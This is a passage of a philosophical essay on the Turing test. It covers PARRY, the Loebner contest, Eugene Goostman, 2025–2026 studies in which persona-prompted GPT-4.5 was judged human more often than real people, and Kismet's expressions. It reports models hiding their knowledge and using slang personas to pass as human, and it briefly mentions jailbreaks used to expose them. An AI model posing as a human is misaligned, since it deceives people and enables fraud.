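Here *r* is a fraction that depends on the provocation. If *r* is 0.3, one insult moves anger from 10 to 13, and a second moves it to 15.1. After each exchange, anger normally falls by 1, fear by 0.3 and mistrust by only 0.05. A 3-point rise therefore wears off after 3 calm exchanges for anger, 10 for fear and 60 for mistrust. Provocation also raises the minimum to which mistrust can fall. The researchers say they chose the actual numbers somewhat arbitrarily.

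These levels affect what PARRY types. It attacks the interviewer when anger is high, and questions the interviewer's motives or ends the interview when fear is high. Compliments calm it unless mistrust is already high, in which case they raise its anger. Most of its replies are complete sentences that the researchers wrote in advance and stored in lists. In one interview, PARRY claims to have evidence against the Mafia, and the interviewer asks whether it is sure. It replies, "You don't believe me?", and all three levels rise. The interviewer then says, "I am doing my best", and PARRY responds with silence.

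PARRY's number labelled "fear" has a small part of the causal role a functionalist would look for, unlike anything in ELIZA. Threats raise it, it lasts for a while, and it leads to avoidance. But fear in a person also changes what they notice, remember, expect and want, whereas PARRY's number mainly helps select sentences. So even a functionalist who thinks a machine could be afraid has little reason to say PARRY was.

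A paranoid patient is also much easier to imitate than an ordinary speaker. PARRY often failed to interpret what the interviewer typed. It could then fall back on a prepared remark about gangsters or crooked gambling, which, as Colby and colleagues point out, would look like the rigidity typical of paranoia. A judge would expect a paranoid patient to ignore a question and start talking about the Mafia, but would take the same behavior in an ordinary speaker as strong evidence that something was wrong. With this persona, bad answers are almost as likely from a human as from a program, so they no longer help the judge tell the two apart.

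Weizenbaum parodied PARRY by announcing a model of infantile autism that responded to everything with silence. He said it would run on "a plain typewriter not connected to a computer at all". The parody caricatures autism and is unfair to PARRY, whose replies did depend on what the interviewer said. But it shows that a program can match a group of people on some measure simply because the measure is so easy to meet.

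### Colby's tests with psychiatrists

Colby's group tested PARRY more carefully than anyone had tested ELIZA. In *A Resemblance Test for the Validation of a Computer Simulation* (1971), Colby, Hilf and colleagues had psychiatrists interview a paranoid patient and a version of PARRY by teletype, one after the other, and rate how paranoid each was. Four patients took part, one of them four times. The psychiatrists did not know that either respondent was a program. A researcher retyped any misspelled messages before PARRY received them. The group reported that the ratings of PARRY satisfactorily resembled those of the patients.

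The researchers didn't tell the judges that a program was involved because judges who know this tend to ask questions meant to detect it instead of questions about paranoia. Secrecy makes sense for testing a model of paranoia, but Turing's interrogator is supposed to try to detect the machine. Informal trials of early versions show how much secrecy could affect the judges' conclusions. Three clinicians diagnosed PARRY as having brain damage. The researchers traced this diagnosis to the program's poor handling of language, which the clinicians had noticed but attributed to a person's impairment.

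In a later test, the judges knew that they had to find a program. In *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews*, Colby and Hilf (1972) had eight psychiatrists, who again did not know about the program, each interview a patient and PARRY. Colby and Hilf sent pairs of transcripts to 100 other psychiatrists and asked which interview was with the patient. Of the 41 who replied, 21 were right. In case psychiatrists knew too little about programs, they then sent the transcripts to 100 members of a computing society. Of the 67 who replied, 32 were right.

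Both groups did about as well as chance. With only 41 replies, however, the success rate among psychiatrists in general could have been anywhere from about 36% to about two-thirds. A more serious problem is that no one who knew about the program could ask it anything. Colby and Hilf accept that an ideal test would let expert judges conduct the interviews themselves, and say that their model would fail it.

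### The first Loebner contest

The first Loebner Prize contest was held at Boston's Computer Museum on 8 November 1991, and its organisers billed it as the first real Turing test. Shieber, who was a referee, gives an unflattering account of it in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1994). Ten judges talked to six programs and two people, called confederates. The judges had no special expertise in computer science, but they knew that some of the participants might be programs. The organisers had planned for four confederates, but equipment failed, and the delay cut each conversation from about fifteen minutes to about seven.

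The organisers knew that no program could survive open questioning, so they limited each conversation to one topic, chosen by the program's author or the confederate, and barred the judges from using "trickery or guile". The judges ranked the eight respondents from least to most human and drew a line to separate the programs from the people.

On average, the judges ranked both confederates above all six programs. But five of the ten judges took the winning program, by Joseph Weintraub, for a human. Two did the same for a program by Colby, and one for a simulated seven-year-old. In total, the judges mistook a program for a human in 8 of 60 judgements, or about 13%. Three judges also mistook Cynthia Clay, who talked about Shakespeare, for a computer, at least one of them because they thought no human would know that much about Shakespeare.

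Weintraub's program used the same kinds of trick as ELIZA, and not always well. When a judge asked, "You're trying to make this difficult for me aren't you?", the program asked what made the judge think it was "trying to make this difficult for you aren't i?" It succeeded largely because Weintraub had chosen "whimsical conversation" as its topic. This is a style of conversation rather than a topic, and it made every irrelevant answer look like the whimsy the program had promised. Shieber calls the tactic "PARRY's finesse".

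After the contest, Shieber asked Weintraub how he would have exposed his own program. Weintraub suggested typing gibberish to see whether the program later repeated it, or asking the same question several times. Shieber pointed out that both would break the rule against trickery.

### Eugene Goostman

The Loebner contest's organisers later dropped the restriction on topics, but programs could still use a persona to limit what judges expected of them. According to *Human-Computer Conversation*, the 1998 winner claimed to be a 14-year-old girl stranded on a desert island. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) notes that the contest continued until 2019.

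Eugene Goostman, the most famous program of this kind, posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy. In a 2014 competition it convinced 33% of the judges that it was human, just above the 30% in Turing's forecast, and some people announced that it had passed the Turing test. Judges could attribute gaps in its knowledge to the boy's age, and odd grammar or missed points to his English, when the same failings would have been suspicious in an educated adult native speaker.

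The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the trial was too small to show how the program would do against interrogators in general, and makes the same objection to Weintraub's 1991 result. When five of ten judges make a mistake, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 80%.

### A weak test or a weak principle?

Critics of the Turing test conclude from this history that people are easy to fool. Shieber compares the judges to people who find meaning in horoscopes and see ships in clouds. Looking for patterns is usually useful, but it leads people to read sense into answers that have none. The results also fit Block's complaint about gullible judges, and he was there as a referee.

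Defenders of the test reply that none of these programs passed anything like the test Turing described. Most of ELIZA's users were not trying to detect a machine. Colby's informed judges only read transcripts, and the Loebner judges had seven minutes and could not ask the most revealing questions. Dennett, who chaired the Loebner committee, had warned in 1985 that tacit limits on the judges' questions often lead to "drastic overestimation" of computer systems. Shieber agrees that the restrictions defeated the test's purpose, because a conversation confined to one topic lacks the breadth that led Turing to choose conversation as the test.

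I think the defenders are right about these particular tests. The programs show that something can persuade some people in a short chat without thinking, but Turing did not claim otherwise. But if the test is good only with skilled interrogators, enough time and no restrictions, its defenders should say in advance how much skill and time are enough. Otherwise, they can dismiss any unwelcome pass by calling the test weak.

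Typing gibberish, as Weintraub suggested, would probably have exposed his program within minutes without anyone looking inside the computer, which also supports the test's defenders. But Weintraub knew what to type because he knew how the program worked, and the experts who easily spotted the 1991 programs recognised many of the tricks from ELIZA. Interrogators facing an unfamiliar kind of unthinking program would lack that advantage and would have to hope that a long enough conversation exposed it.

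## GPT-4.5 and the three-party tests of 2025 and 2026

Defenders of the Turing test could explain away the successes of early programs because the judges were unsuspecting, had little time, or could not ask what they liked. The results of language models are harder to explain away. The cognitive scientists Jones and Bergen (2026) report in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* that interrogators choosing between a real person and GPT-4.5, a language model from OpenAI, took the model for the person in 73% of games. They released their first results in March 2025, and the journal PNAS published them, with a longer test added, in May 2026.

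### How the test worked

Jones and Bergen recruited 126 undergraduates at UC San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person played eight games, four as the interrogator and four as the human competing against the machine. The interrogator saw two chats side by side and had up to five minutes to question both players. The interrogator then picked the player who seemed human, rated their own confidence and gave a reason.

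The researchers defined a machine's win rate as the share of games in which interrogators picked it as the human. Random guessing would produce a win rate of 50%, so they counted a machine as passing if its win rate was not reliably below that. They also tested whether any machine did reliably better than 50%, though nobody had proposed this as a requirement. They publicly registered these hypotheses in advance, so they could not choose a convenient standard after seeing the results.

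Several earlier experiments had used the two-party test, in which the interrogator talks to one hidden partner and says whether it is human. In one of them, people judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time and the later GPT-4o 77% of the time. These figures do not show that anyone would have picked either model over a person, because the interrogators never had to choose between the two. They could compare their partner only with a general idea of how people type, and an interrogator inclined to trust strangers could call every partner human. In a three-party test, the interrogator has a real person for comparison and knows that exactly one of the two partners is a machine.

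How a language model converses depends heavily on its prompt, the text given to it beforehand to tell it what to do. Jones and Bergen used two prompts. Both explained the game and supplied facts that a human player would know, such as recent news and either the payment for taking part or the psychology courses then on offer. The basic prompt told the model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator it was human. The persona prompt added a character to play, a rather introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen chose this persona after trying five prompts and seven models in an exploratory study.

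Their software also delayed each of the machine's messages by a time that depended on the length of that message and the one before it. The delay serves the same purpose as the thirty seconds that Turing's respondent takes to do a sum.

The players included LLaMa-3.1-405B, a model from Meta, as well as GPT-4o and ELIZA, the keyword program from the 1960s, for comparison. The win rates were:

| Machine | Undergraduates, 5 minutes | Prolific, 5 minutes | Both groups, 5 minutes | Prolific, 15 minutes |
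|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% | – |
| LLaMa, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5, persona | – | – | – | 59% |
| LLaMa, basic prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% | – |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% | – |

By the 30% standard that some people applied to Eugene Goostman, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa would have passed even with the basic prompt. The 50% standard separates the machines more clearly. With the persona, GPT-4.5 scored reliably above 50% in both groups, which means that interrogators judged it to be the human more often than they chose the real people it played against.

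LLaMa's pass is less secure. Among the undergraduates it won 49 of 108 games, which is compatible with a true win rate anywhere from about 36% to 55%. Failing to show that interrogators could identify LLaMa does not show that they couldn't. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA partly to address this problem. Interrogators identified ELIZA in 77% of its games, so they can't all have been guessing. The test could therefore detect a large difference between a machine and a person, though it could still have missed a small one.

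Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, so it was not strictly indistinguishable from a person. Anyone who knew about this tendency could identify GPT-4.5 in 73% of games by choosing the player the interrogator had judged to be human. Jones and Bergen accept that this might look like a failure of imitation, but they point out that people also differ in how human they seem. If two real people competed, one might win most of the games because of their personality or writing style. They conclude that the win rate measures how well a player fits the interrogator's idea of a human, and GPT-4.5 fitted that idea better than most of the humans did.

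### More time

Five minutes, Turing's own figure, is short. The typical conversation had eight messages, so an interrogator might put about four questions to each player. Jones and Bergen therefore ran another test with 205 people from Prolific, in which every game lasted fifteen minutes and the typical conversation had 22 messages. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona. GPT-5 won 59% of its games, and LLaMa won 56%.

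The extra time may have helped interrogators a little. Only LLaMa and ELIZA faced Prolific interrogators in both the short and the long games. LLaMa's win rate fell from 65% in the short games to 56% in the long ones, and ELIZA's fell from 27% to 17%. Either drop could be due to chance, and the participants were different people, but both rates would be expected to fall if longer questioning helps. Interrogators still could not reliably identify LLaMa. Jones and Bergen suggest that tests lasting an hour or more might be more demanding. They also suggest recruiting experts, paying interrogators for correct answers, and letting them practise with feedback.

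### What the interrogators asked

Turing imagined an interrogator who asks about sonnets, sums and chess, but interrogators tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of the five-minute games. They made small talk in 61% of the games, asking about the other player's day or job, and in half they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. In 19% they asked outright whether the player was human.

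Questions about the weather and about human experiences were among the least useful for telling the human from the model. Jones and Bergen suggest that this is because people have written a great deal about being in love or feeling the wind on their faces, and models are trained on these descriptions. A model can therefore describe the feeling of wind convincingly even though it has no body.

Interrogators did best when they typed something strange, such as nonsense words or random letters, or when they tried a "jailbreak", an instruction intended to make a model ignore its prompt. After the 1991 Loebner contest, Joseph Weintraub had recommended gibberish as a way to expose his own program, and the advice still seems good. But few interrogators tried these methods, and Jones and Bergen did not assign them at random. Those who used them may have been better at the game for other reasons, so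 the results cannot show whether the gibberish itself helped.

The undergraduates were more accurate than the people from Prolific. They asked more questions about logic and mathematics, but this does not explain the whole difference, since they did better with nearly every kind of question. They may have benefited from playing against fellow students, because they could ask about local lunch spots or test their knowledge of the latest slang. Even so, they judged GPT-4.5, rather than the other student, to be the human in 69% of its games.

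When interrogators explained their choices, they most often mentioned style, such as a typing error (27%), or the flow of the conversation, such as a player who kept avoiding questions (23%). Many reported only a gut feeling. Their verdicts were most accurate when they relied on how directly a player dealt with questions, or on a player's ignorance. Ignorance might have exposed a machine in 1950, but by 2025 a machine had to hide much of its knowledge to seem human. One interrogator correctly judged a player to be human because the player "didn't know something that any AI should know".

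This change in expectations also helps to explain ELIZA's 23%. Some interrogators may have been careless or gullible, but others picked ELIZA as the human because it seemed sarcastic or too rude to be an AI. They expected a machine to behave like a helpful modern chatbot, an expectation nobody could have had in 1966.

### Tests that caught the machine

Interrogators have done much better in other three-party tests. Jones and Bergen mention earlier experiments in which people identified older language models more than 90% of the time. In one experiment with GPT-4-Turbo and no time limit on conversations, only one participant misidentified the model.

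Unlimited time is not the only difference between the experiments. GPT-4-Turbo is an older model than GPT-4.5. The persona also matters a great deal, since interrogators identified GPT-4.5 in 64% of games when it had only the basic prompt, and GPT-4o in 79%. The model and the prompt could therefore account for much of the gap. The participants, their motivation and the instructions given to the human players may matter too. To measure the effect of time, researchers would have to vary it while using the same model, prompt and kind of participant.

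A live test in *Can Machines Imitate Humans?* (Zhang, Dellaferrera and colleagues, 2022, later expanded) also suggests that time is not the whole explanation. Each judge used a mobile app to question a person and GPT-3.5-Turbo, another older OpenAI model. The app randomly set each conversation to 1, 5, 10 or 20 exchanges. The judges identified the machine every time, even when they could ask only one question.

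The same researchers had asked other people to judge conversations that they could read but not join. These readers found ChatGPT-3.5 much harder to detect than the live judges did, and it was a better imitator than most other models in the study. Zhang and colleagues give two likely reasons. The live judges chose the topics and could design questions to expose a machine, whereas the readers saw chats on set topics between players who were not trying to expose anyone. The live judges could also compare two answers to the same question.

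This is good evidence for Turing's decision to let the interrogator ask the questions, and it supports the earlier doubt about Colby's transcript tests.

### What people miss

*Can Machines Imitate Humans?* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, September 2025) is a much larger version of the same project and reports 72,191 "Turing-like" tests. The team collected answers from 636 people and 37 AI systems on six tasks. The language tasks were writing captions for pictures, giving the first word that comes to mind, and holding a conversation. The others were estimating colours, naming the objects in a picture, and predicting where people would look. Judges saw single answers or transcripts and said whether each came from a human or a machine.

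In the conversation task, judges called human players human 66% of the time, but they also called AI players human 53% of the time. A verdict of "human" thus has a likelihood ratio of about 1.25 (66/53) in favour of the player being human. If the odds were even beforehand, that verdict raises the probability that the player is human from 50% to only about 55%. The judges' verdicts were therefore very weak evidence about who was human, let alone about what was thinking.

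The word task shows that a successful imitation can mean little when the display is small. Judges called people's associations human 58% of the time, and those of the best imitator, a version of GPT-3, 59% of the time. A single word gives a judge almost no evidence, so many different processes could produce an answer that looks human.

Judges may fail to tell a machine from a person because the machine's answers are like people's, or because the judges overlook differences. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, tried to separate these possibilities. They used short stories about lies, irony and misunderstandings, each followed by a question about why a character had said or done something. They paired a person's answer with one from GPT-4 or GPT-5, and kept only answers that were fully correct, so that nobody could identify the author by spotting a mistake in the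 reasoning. Each of 3,824 people judged one pair.

The researchers measured accuracy on a scale where 0 means guessing. When the machine was GPT-4, people scored 1.36 if they had to find the machine's answer and 1.10 if they had to find the human's. With GPT-5, these scores fell to 0.77 and 0.27. People still did better than chance, but only slightly when looking for the human's answer.

Yet a simple statistical model using twelve features of the writing, such as length, punctuation and typing errors, could still sort the GPT-4 pairs with 98% accuracy and the GPT-5 pairs with 92.5%. GPT-4's answers had been longer than people's, and many judges still treated length as a clue with GPT-5, although it no longer helped. Denser punctuation and fewer typing errors now distinguished the machine's answers, but most judges made little use of these clues. Judges who often used chatbots had adjusted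 better, at least when they were looking for the machine's answer.

Zhao and colleagues also used the models as judges. GPT-4 did badly, and when it had to find the human answer, it usually picked the machine's. GPT-5 scored above 2 on both tasks, much better than people did, but it was less good at explaining its choices. For example, its explanations listed greater detail as a sign of machine writing, but greater detail made it more likely to judge an answer human. A model's explanation is also a display, and in this case it did not match the basis for the model's choices.

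These results show that when people cannot tell a model from a human, the reason may be the limits of their own judgment. They do not show that a statistical model would have caught GPT-4.5 in a live chat. Zhao and colleagues did not ask GPT-4 or GPT-5 to imitate people when responding to the stories, whereas Jones and Bergen instructed GPT-4.5 to use slang as part of its persona.

They also show that a detectable difference need not be relevant to thought. Commas and typing errors helped to identify the author even when both answers explained the character's behaviour correctly. An interrogator can therefore fail to detect a machine, or detect one for reasons unrelated to thinking.

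### What a pass shows

The least disputed conclusion is that some language models can pass for a person in a short typed conversation. Jones and Bergen worry about "counterfeit people", Dennett's phrase for systems that pose as humans, and about their use in fraud and political persuasion. That danger exists whether or not the systems think.

It is more controversial whether passing the test is also evidence of intelligence. As Jones and Bergen put it, Turing argued that if people cannot tell a human from a machine, they have no grounds for calling only the human intelligent. Like his appeal to the polite convention, this argument leaves out the fact that people have similar bodies.

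The strongest evidence in favour of the test is that ELIZA failed it with the same interrogators and rules as GPT-4.5. A machine like GPT-4.5 is therefore much more likely to pass than a program that rearranges keywords, so a pass is good evidence that a machine doesn't work in such a simple way. But neither score shows how well an unthinking system could do if engineers trained it on an enormous amount of human writing.

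The effect of the persona makes it difficult to treat the win rate as a measure of thinking. GPT-4.5 had the same network, and so the same basic abilities, when it won 36% of its games without the persona as when it won 73% with it. The persona changed how it used those abilities. The researchers did not test the parts of the persona separately, so nobody knows how much of the improvement came from slang, shyness or seeming to know less, but none of these makes a player more intelligent.

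Jones and Bergen deny that the prompt undermines the pass. They argue that every program needs instructions and that engineers could train a model to behave this way without a prompt. That seems right as a defence of the claim that GPT-4.5 can imitate people. It gives less support to the claim that the game tests intelligence, because the researchers helped GPT-4.5 by describing the kind of person to be. The man in Turing's original game has to decide for himself how to seem like a woman. In UC San Diego's article about the experiments, *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the models can appear human but may be less able "to figure out what it would take to appear human-like".

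Weizenbaum wrote most of ELIZA's best lines, but the prompt gave GPT-4.5 only a general description of a persona. The model had to apply that description to questions the researchers could not have predicted. Doing this well takes some skill, even when someone else invented the character.

The machine's persona, an introverted teenager, may have helped it as paranoia helped PARRY, by excusing short or ignorant answers. Jones and Bergen reply that the machine had to beat a real person in each game, and that it could not do so with superficial tricks alone. The comparison makes the test harder than PARRY's, but it does not guarantee that the interrogators compared the players' thinking. If they treated slang as human and careful sentences as artificial, a machine could beat an articulate person on style. Giving the human players the same persona would help to settle this, and Jones and Bergen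 suggest that people might then have equalled the machine.

GPT-4o and ELIZA had almost the same win rate, although GPT-4o can do far more. A defender of the test can fairly reply that it was never meant to rank the machines that fail it. In that case, though, a rising win rate does not measure rising intelligence.

The standard for passing also changes as people learn about machines. Interrogators who discover that a new model uses too much punctuation may start to catch it, and the next model may learn to use less. An unchanged machine could therefore pass in January and fail in June. This adds to Block's objection to defining thinking by the verdicts of human judges.

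### Resemblance and achievement

Jones and Bergen think their test is best described as a measure of humanlikeness. Bergen suggests in the university's article that GPT-4.5 and LLaMa won by making mistakes as people do, rather than by showing the skill in mathematics and logic that he thinks Turing had in mind. To pass the test, a machine that is better at answering hard questions has to hide more of its ability.

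An alternative is to judge a machine by what it achieves. A mathematician can check a proof without deciding whether a person wrote it, and a typing error does not make the proof any better. This avoids the main weaknesses of human judges in the imitation game, because the result does not depend on what they expect a machine to sound like or whether they have noticed how it uses commas. Dennett's simulated mathematician, who produces real proofs, would pass this test without resembling a person in any other way.

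Zhang and colleagues found almost no correlation between how well AI systems imitated people and how well they scored on standard measures of performance. A caption, for example, may describe a picture accurately and still look machine-made, or look human and be wrong. Evaluators should therefore not rely on imitation tests to judge whether a system can do a task well, or on performance scores to judge whether it could deceive people.

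Tests of achievement have an advantage when the worry is that a machine merely repeats its training. A model that proves a theorem nobody had proved before cannot have copied the complete proof from a human author. It may have combined familiar methods, but mathematicians do that too. Other tests of achievement are less convincing. Jones and Bergen note that high scores on fixed sets of questions may reflect memorised answers or shortcuts, and they see conversation as a useful addition because an interrogator can follow up any suspicious answer.

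Some researchers want to stop comparing AI with people. CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), an announcement from an AI research centre at Cambridge, describes an article in *Science* that argues against judging progress by whether an AI system can imitate, match or replace a human. The concern is that the ideal behind Turing's game still shapes how people talk about general intelligence, even though few researchers use the game itself as a benchmark. It also applies to some tests of achievement, since "better than a human expert" is still a comparison with humans.

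Success at hard problems would also not satisfy everyone who doubts that a machine that passes the test thinks. A machine that can tackle many unfamiliar problems is harder to dismiss than Mays's machine for intelligence tests, but his question about how it gets its results still applies. A proof found by trying billions of combinations is as valid as one found by seeing why the theorem is true, and someone checking the proof can't always tell how it was found.

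## A cartoon face that furrows its brow, and the robot Kismet

Whether a furrowed brow on the screen reveals anything about a machine's work depends on what makes the brow move, and an onlooker can't see that in the drawing. The face might still seem to show something that a finished proof does not, because the onlooker can watch it while the machine is working.

### Three ways to move the brow

Three computers could display the same cartoon face but furrow its brow for different reasons. In the timer face, a clock furrows the brow for six seconds every minute. In the load face, the brow furrows when the processor is busy. In the difficulty face, the computer keeps an estimate of how hard its current problem is, which rises when attempts fail and falls when they make progress. A high estimate both furrows the brow and makes the computer change its approach, for example by dropping a method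 or breaking the problem into parts.

Suppose an onlooker sees the frown on one of these computers while it is working on a hard problem. To illustrate the reasoning, the table gives made-up probabilities of the frown if the computer thinks and if it does not.

| Face | Chance of a frown if the computer thinks | Chance of a frown if it does not | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timer | 10% | 10% | 1 |
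| Load | 86% | 81% | 1.06 |
| Difficulty | 80% | 40% | 2 |

The timer face frowns a tenth of the time regardless of what the computer is doing, so its frown is not evidence about the computer's work.

Suppose a hard problem keeps the processor busy 90% of the time in a computer that thinks and 85% of the time in one that doesn't. Suppose the load face furrows its brow 95% of the time when the processor is busy and, because the drawing is slow to update, 2% of the time when it is idle. The frown is then about 48 times as likely with a busy processor as with an idle one, which makes it excellent evidence of activity, whether the computer is working on the problem or running a virus scan. But both kinds of computer are busy about equally often when working on the problem, so the frown does almost nothing to distinguish them.

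The difficulty face does better because not every computer can detect that a problem is hard. The figures are based on the assumption that a thinking computer would detect this 80% of the time, and an unthinking one, using a crude measure such as the problem's length, 40% of the time. The 40% may be too low. Programs that solve logic puzzles often count their dead ends and restart after too many, and few people would say that these programs think. If the figure were 70%, the ratio would be only about 1.1, rather than 2.

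An onlooker who began by giving the computer a 10% chance of being a thinker would stay at 10% after a frown from the timer face. The load face would raise the figure to 10.5%, and the difficulty face to 18%. Someone who doesn't know what moves the brow has to average over the possibilities. If they think there is a 70% chance of a timer, a 20% chance of a link to processor load and a 10% chance of a difficulty estimate, the ratio is about 1.2. (This assumes that thinking and unthinking computers are equally likely to have each kind of face.)

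The onlooker can learn more without opening the computer. A brow that furrows when the computer has nothing to do is probably on a timer. Compressing a long film keeps a processor busy but is not difficult, so a face that shows processor load would furrow its brow, while a face that shows difficulty would stay calm. The most informative test would be a problem that looks easy but turns out to be hard. If the brow furrows only after the first attempts fail, it is probably responding to how the work is going.

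Even so, ten frowns from the difficulty face are not independent, because a single estimate produces them all, so their combined ratio is not 2 multiplied by itself ten times (1,024). Once the onlooker knows how well the estimate tracks difficulty, further frowns add little evidence, and they would add none for someone who could read the estimate on a dial.

The computer's use of such an estimate is what matters. A functionalist could say that the estimate plays a small part of the role that puzzlement plays in a person, since failure raises it and it leads the computer to try a new approach. The brow has no part in solving the problem, so the computer would work just as well with the face switched off.

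### How Kismet makes a face

Kismet, a robot head that Cynthia Breazeal built at MIT, is a real machine whose face depends on its internal states. *Emotion and sociable humanoid robots* (Breazeal, 2003) explains how it works. The head is about one and a half times the size of an adult's, and 15 of its 21 independent movements control features such as the eyelids, eyebrows, lips and ears. Its cameras detect colour, movement and faces, and its software can classify a speaker's tone of voice as, for example, praising, scolding or soothing.

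Three processes called drives set the robot's main goals, which are to engage with people, engage with toys, and rest now and then. Each drive has a level that should stay within a middle range. If nobody appears for a long time, the social drive becomes under-stimulated, and the robot looks for a face. If someone comes too close or moves too much, the drive becomes overwhelmed, and the robot avoids contact.

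The software judges what the sensors pick up in the light of these drives. A gently moving toy counts as desirable if the robot is seeking toys, but as undesirable if it is seeking people. A toy that is very close and moving fast counts as a threat. The software gives each such judgement three scores between −1,250 and +1,250:

- Arousal measures how stimulating the thing is.
- Valence measures how favourable it is.
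- Stance measures how far the robot should approach it or withdraw.

Breazeal added stance partly because anger and fear have similar arousal and valence, but anger tends to lead to attack and fear to escape. A threatening toy scores 1,200 for arousal, −1,000 for valence and −1,000 for stance.

Nine emotion processes, including fear, anger, joy and sorrow, then compete. Each uses only the scores that fit its profile, and the most active process wins. Breazeal had tried averaging all the scores, but when a tired robot met a threatening toy, its arousal came out neutral and it failed to escape. The winning process can trigger a behaviour, such as fleeing, and it also sends its overall arousal, valence and stance to the face.

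These three numbers pick out a point in what Breazeal calls affect space. The software turns the point into a facial posture by blending stored postures:

face = arousal part + valence part + stance part

arousal part = *a* × surprised posture + (1 − *a*) × tired posture

valence part = *b* × content posture + (1 − *b*) × unhappy posture

Here *a* and *b* rise from 0 to 1 as arousal and valence rise from their lowest values to their highest. If the scales are linear, the scores for the threatening toy give *a* = 0.98 and *b* = 0.1, so the arousal part is almost entirely the surprised posture and the valence part is mostly the unhappy one. The stance part similarly blends an accepting posture with a stern one. Near the points for anger, fear and disgust, the stance part also mixes in a special posture, such as a grimace for fear.

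Kismet's brow furrows as valence falls. A scolding voice or an unwanted toy lowers valence, so Kismet can frown for reasons unrelated to a hard problem. The robot also tracks how long each behaviour, such as searching for a face, has gone without reaching its goal. A long delay lowers valence and makes the face stern, with knitted brows and folded ears. If the delay continues, the stance score slowly shifts from withdrawal towards approach, which moves the robot towards anger.

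Kismet's face is more like the difficulty face than the other two cartoon faces, because an internal measure of trouble moves the brow and also influences what the robot does next. Breazeal set the threshold for showing an emotion lower than the threshold for acting on it, so the expression helps predict the behaviour. For example, someone who shakes a toy near the robot's eyes will see a fearful expression before the robot shuts its eyes and turns away.

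The resemblance is limited, though. Kismet faces simple difficulties, such as the absence of a toy, and has a small set of responses that Breazeal designed. Its emotion processes are closer to PARRY's numbers for fear and anger than to a person's puzzlement, although they control a head, whereas PARRY's numbers only affected its choice of sentences. A stern look from Kismet is some evidence that it is failing to reach a goal, but much weaker evidence that it thinks.

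People can also misread the look. Breazeal showed still pictures of Kismet to 17 people, most of them 12-year-olds, and asked them to pick one of ten labels for each expression. Only 54% of the answers for the stern face were "stern". Others were "anger" or "sorrow", probably because of the knitted brow.

### Whether Kismet can smile

When Breazeal writes about Kismet's emotions, she puts the word in quotation marks if she means only an analogy with animals or people. Proudfoot (2013), in *Can a Robot Smile?*, points out that roboticists are less careful about expressions. They write that Kismet smiles or frowns, and leave out the quotation marks.

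Proudfoot draws on Wittgenstein to separate two senses of "smile". In the anatomical sense, anything smiles if its features have the right arrangement. Kismet, an emoticon, and a patient baring her teeth for her orthodontist all smile in this sense. In what Proudfoot calls the embedded sense, a smile has a meaning that a grimace or a facial tic lacks. This meaning does not come from a feeling of happiness, since an insincere smile is still a smile.

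Proudfoot holds that an embedded smile has to belong to a normal range of changing expressions. Wittgenstein imagines someone who has only ever seen faces with a fixed smile. He suggests that the smile would be just part of a face's anatomy until one of the faces changed. He also doubts that people would react normally to a face that switched abruptly between five positions. Kismet's features move smoothly, but Proudfoot finds its expressions too limited and too regular to count as normal.

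Better engineering might solve that problem, so Proudfoot puts more weight on a further condition, that a smile must have the right surroundings in a life. Wittgenstein says he can see a pictured smile as kind if he imagines it directed at a child at play, and as malicious if he imagines it directed at an enemy's suffering. Proudfoot says Kismet's smile is not friendly, kind or malicious, because the robot has none of the other behaviour that goes with those attitudes.

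She concludes that Kismet does not smile in the embedded sense. She calls it a "smiling-machine", comparing it to a pianola, which "reads" the holes in a roll of paper and plays the notes without understanding anything. Kismet produces smiles and frowns in response to the kinds of event that make people smile and frown, but it does not express emotions or communicate by doing so.

The timer face clearly fails her test. Wittgenstein imagines a man whose expressions of sorrow and joy alternate with the ticking of a clock, and denies that he would show the characteristic pattern of either. The difficulty face does a little better, because its frown follows failed attempts and precedes a change of method, which makes it more like puzzlement than anger or disapproval. These surroundings are of the right kind, though thin compared with a person's life.

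Proudfoot acknowledges that her standard seems to imply that babies do not smile either, because a two-month-old's smile is neither kind nor malicious. Yet psychologists usually say that social smiling begins at about that age. She responds that babies may have primitive expressions, since their faces vary more than Kismet's and their smiles occur in many more contexts. This is reasonable, but it makes smiling a matter of degree. A future robot with a much richer life than Kismet's could come closer to smiling, and her argument does not limit how close.

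Proudfoot (2014), in *Turing's Three Senses of "Emotional"*, goes further and says that calling a robot's display a smile implies that the robot has the relevant emotion. This is hard to reconcile with her earlier point about insincere smiles, but her warning about vocabulary is still good. Someone who describes the cartoon face as "puzzled" in a manual assumes an answer to the question that the face was supposed to help settle. Turing was more cautious when he described training a machine with "pain" and "pleasure" signals, and said that his definitions did not presuppose that the machine had feelings.

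### Seeing thought in a face

Other remarks by Wittgenstein seem to support the case for the cartoon face. He writes, "The human body is the best picture of the human soul." He also says that people describe a face as sad or bored straight away, often without being able to describe its features in any other way, rather than first seeing contortions and then inferring joy, grief or boredom from them. Rhie, in *The Face of the Work of Art*, takes this as a rejection of the idea, which he traces to Descartes, that the mind lies hidden behind an inexpressive body.

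But Wittgenstein says something similar about drawings and music. A few lines can make a face with a distinct expression, and he thinks it is a mistake to treat that expression as something separate from the drawing. Rhie says the same of an emotion in a piece of music, which is present only in the music. So an onlooker who sees puzzlement in the cartoon is right that the drawing has a puzzled expression. This does not show that the computer is puzzled, just as a plaintive melody does not show that the piano is sad.

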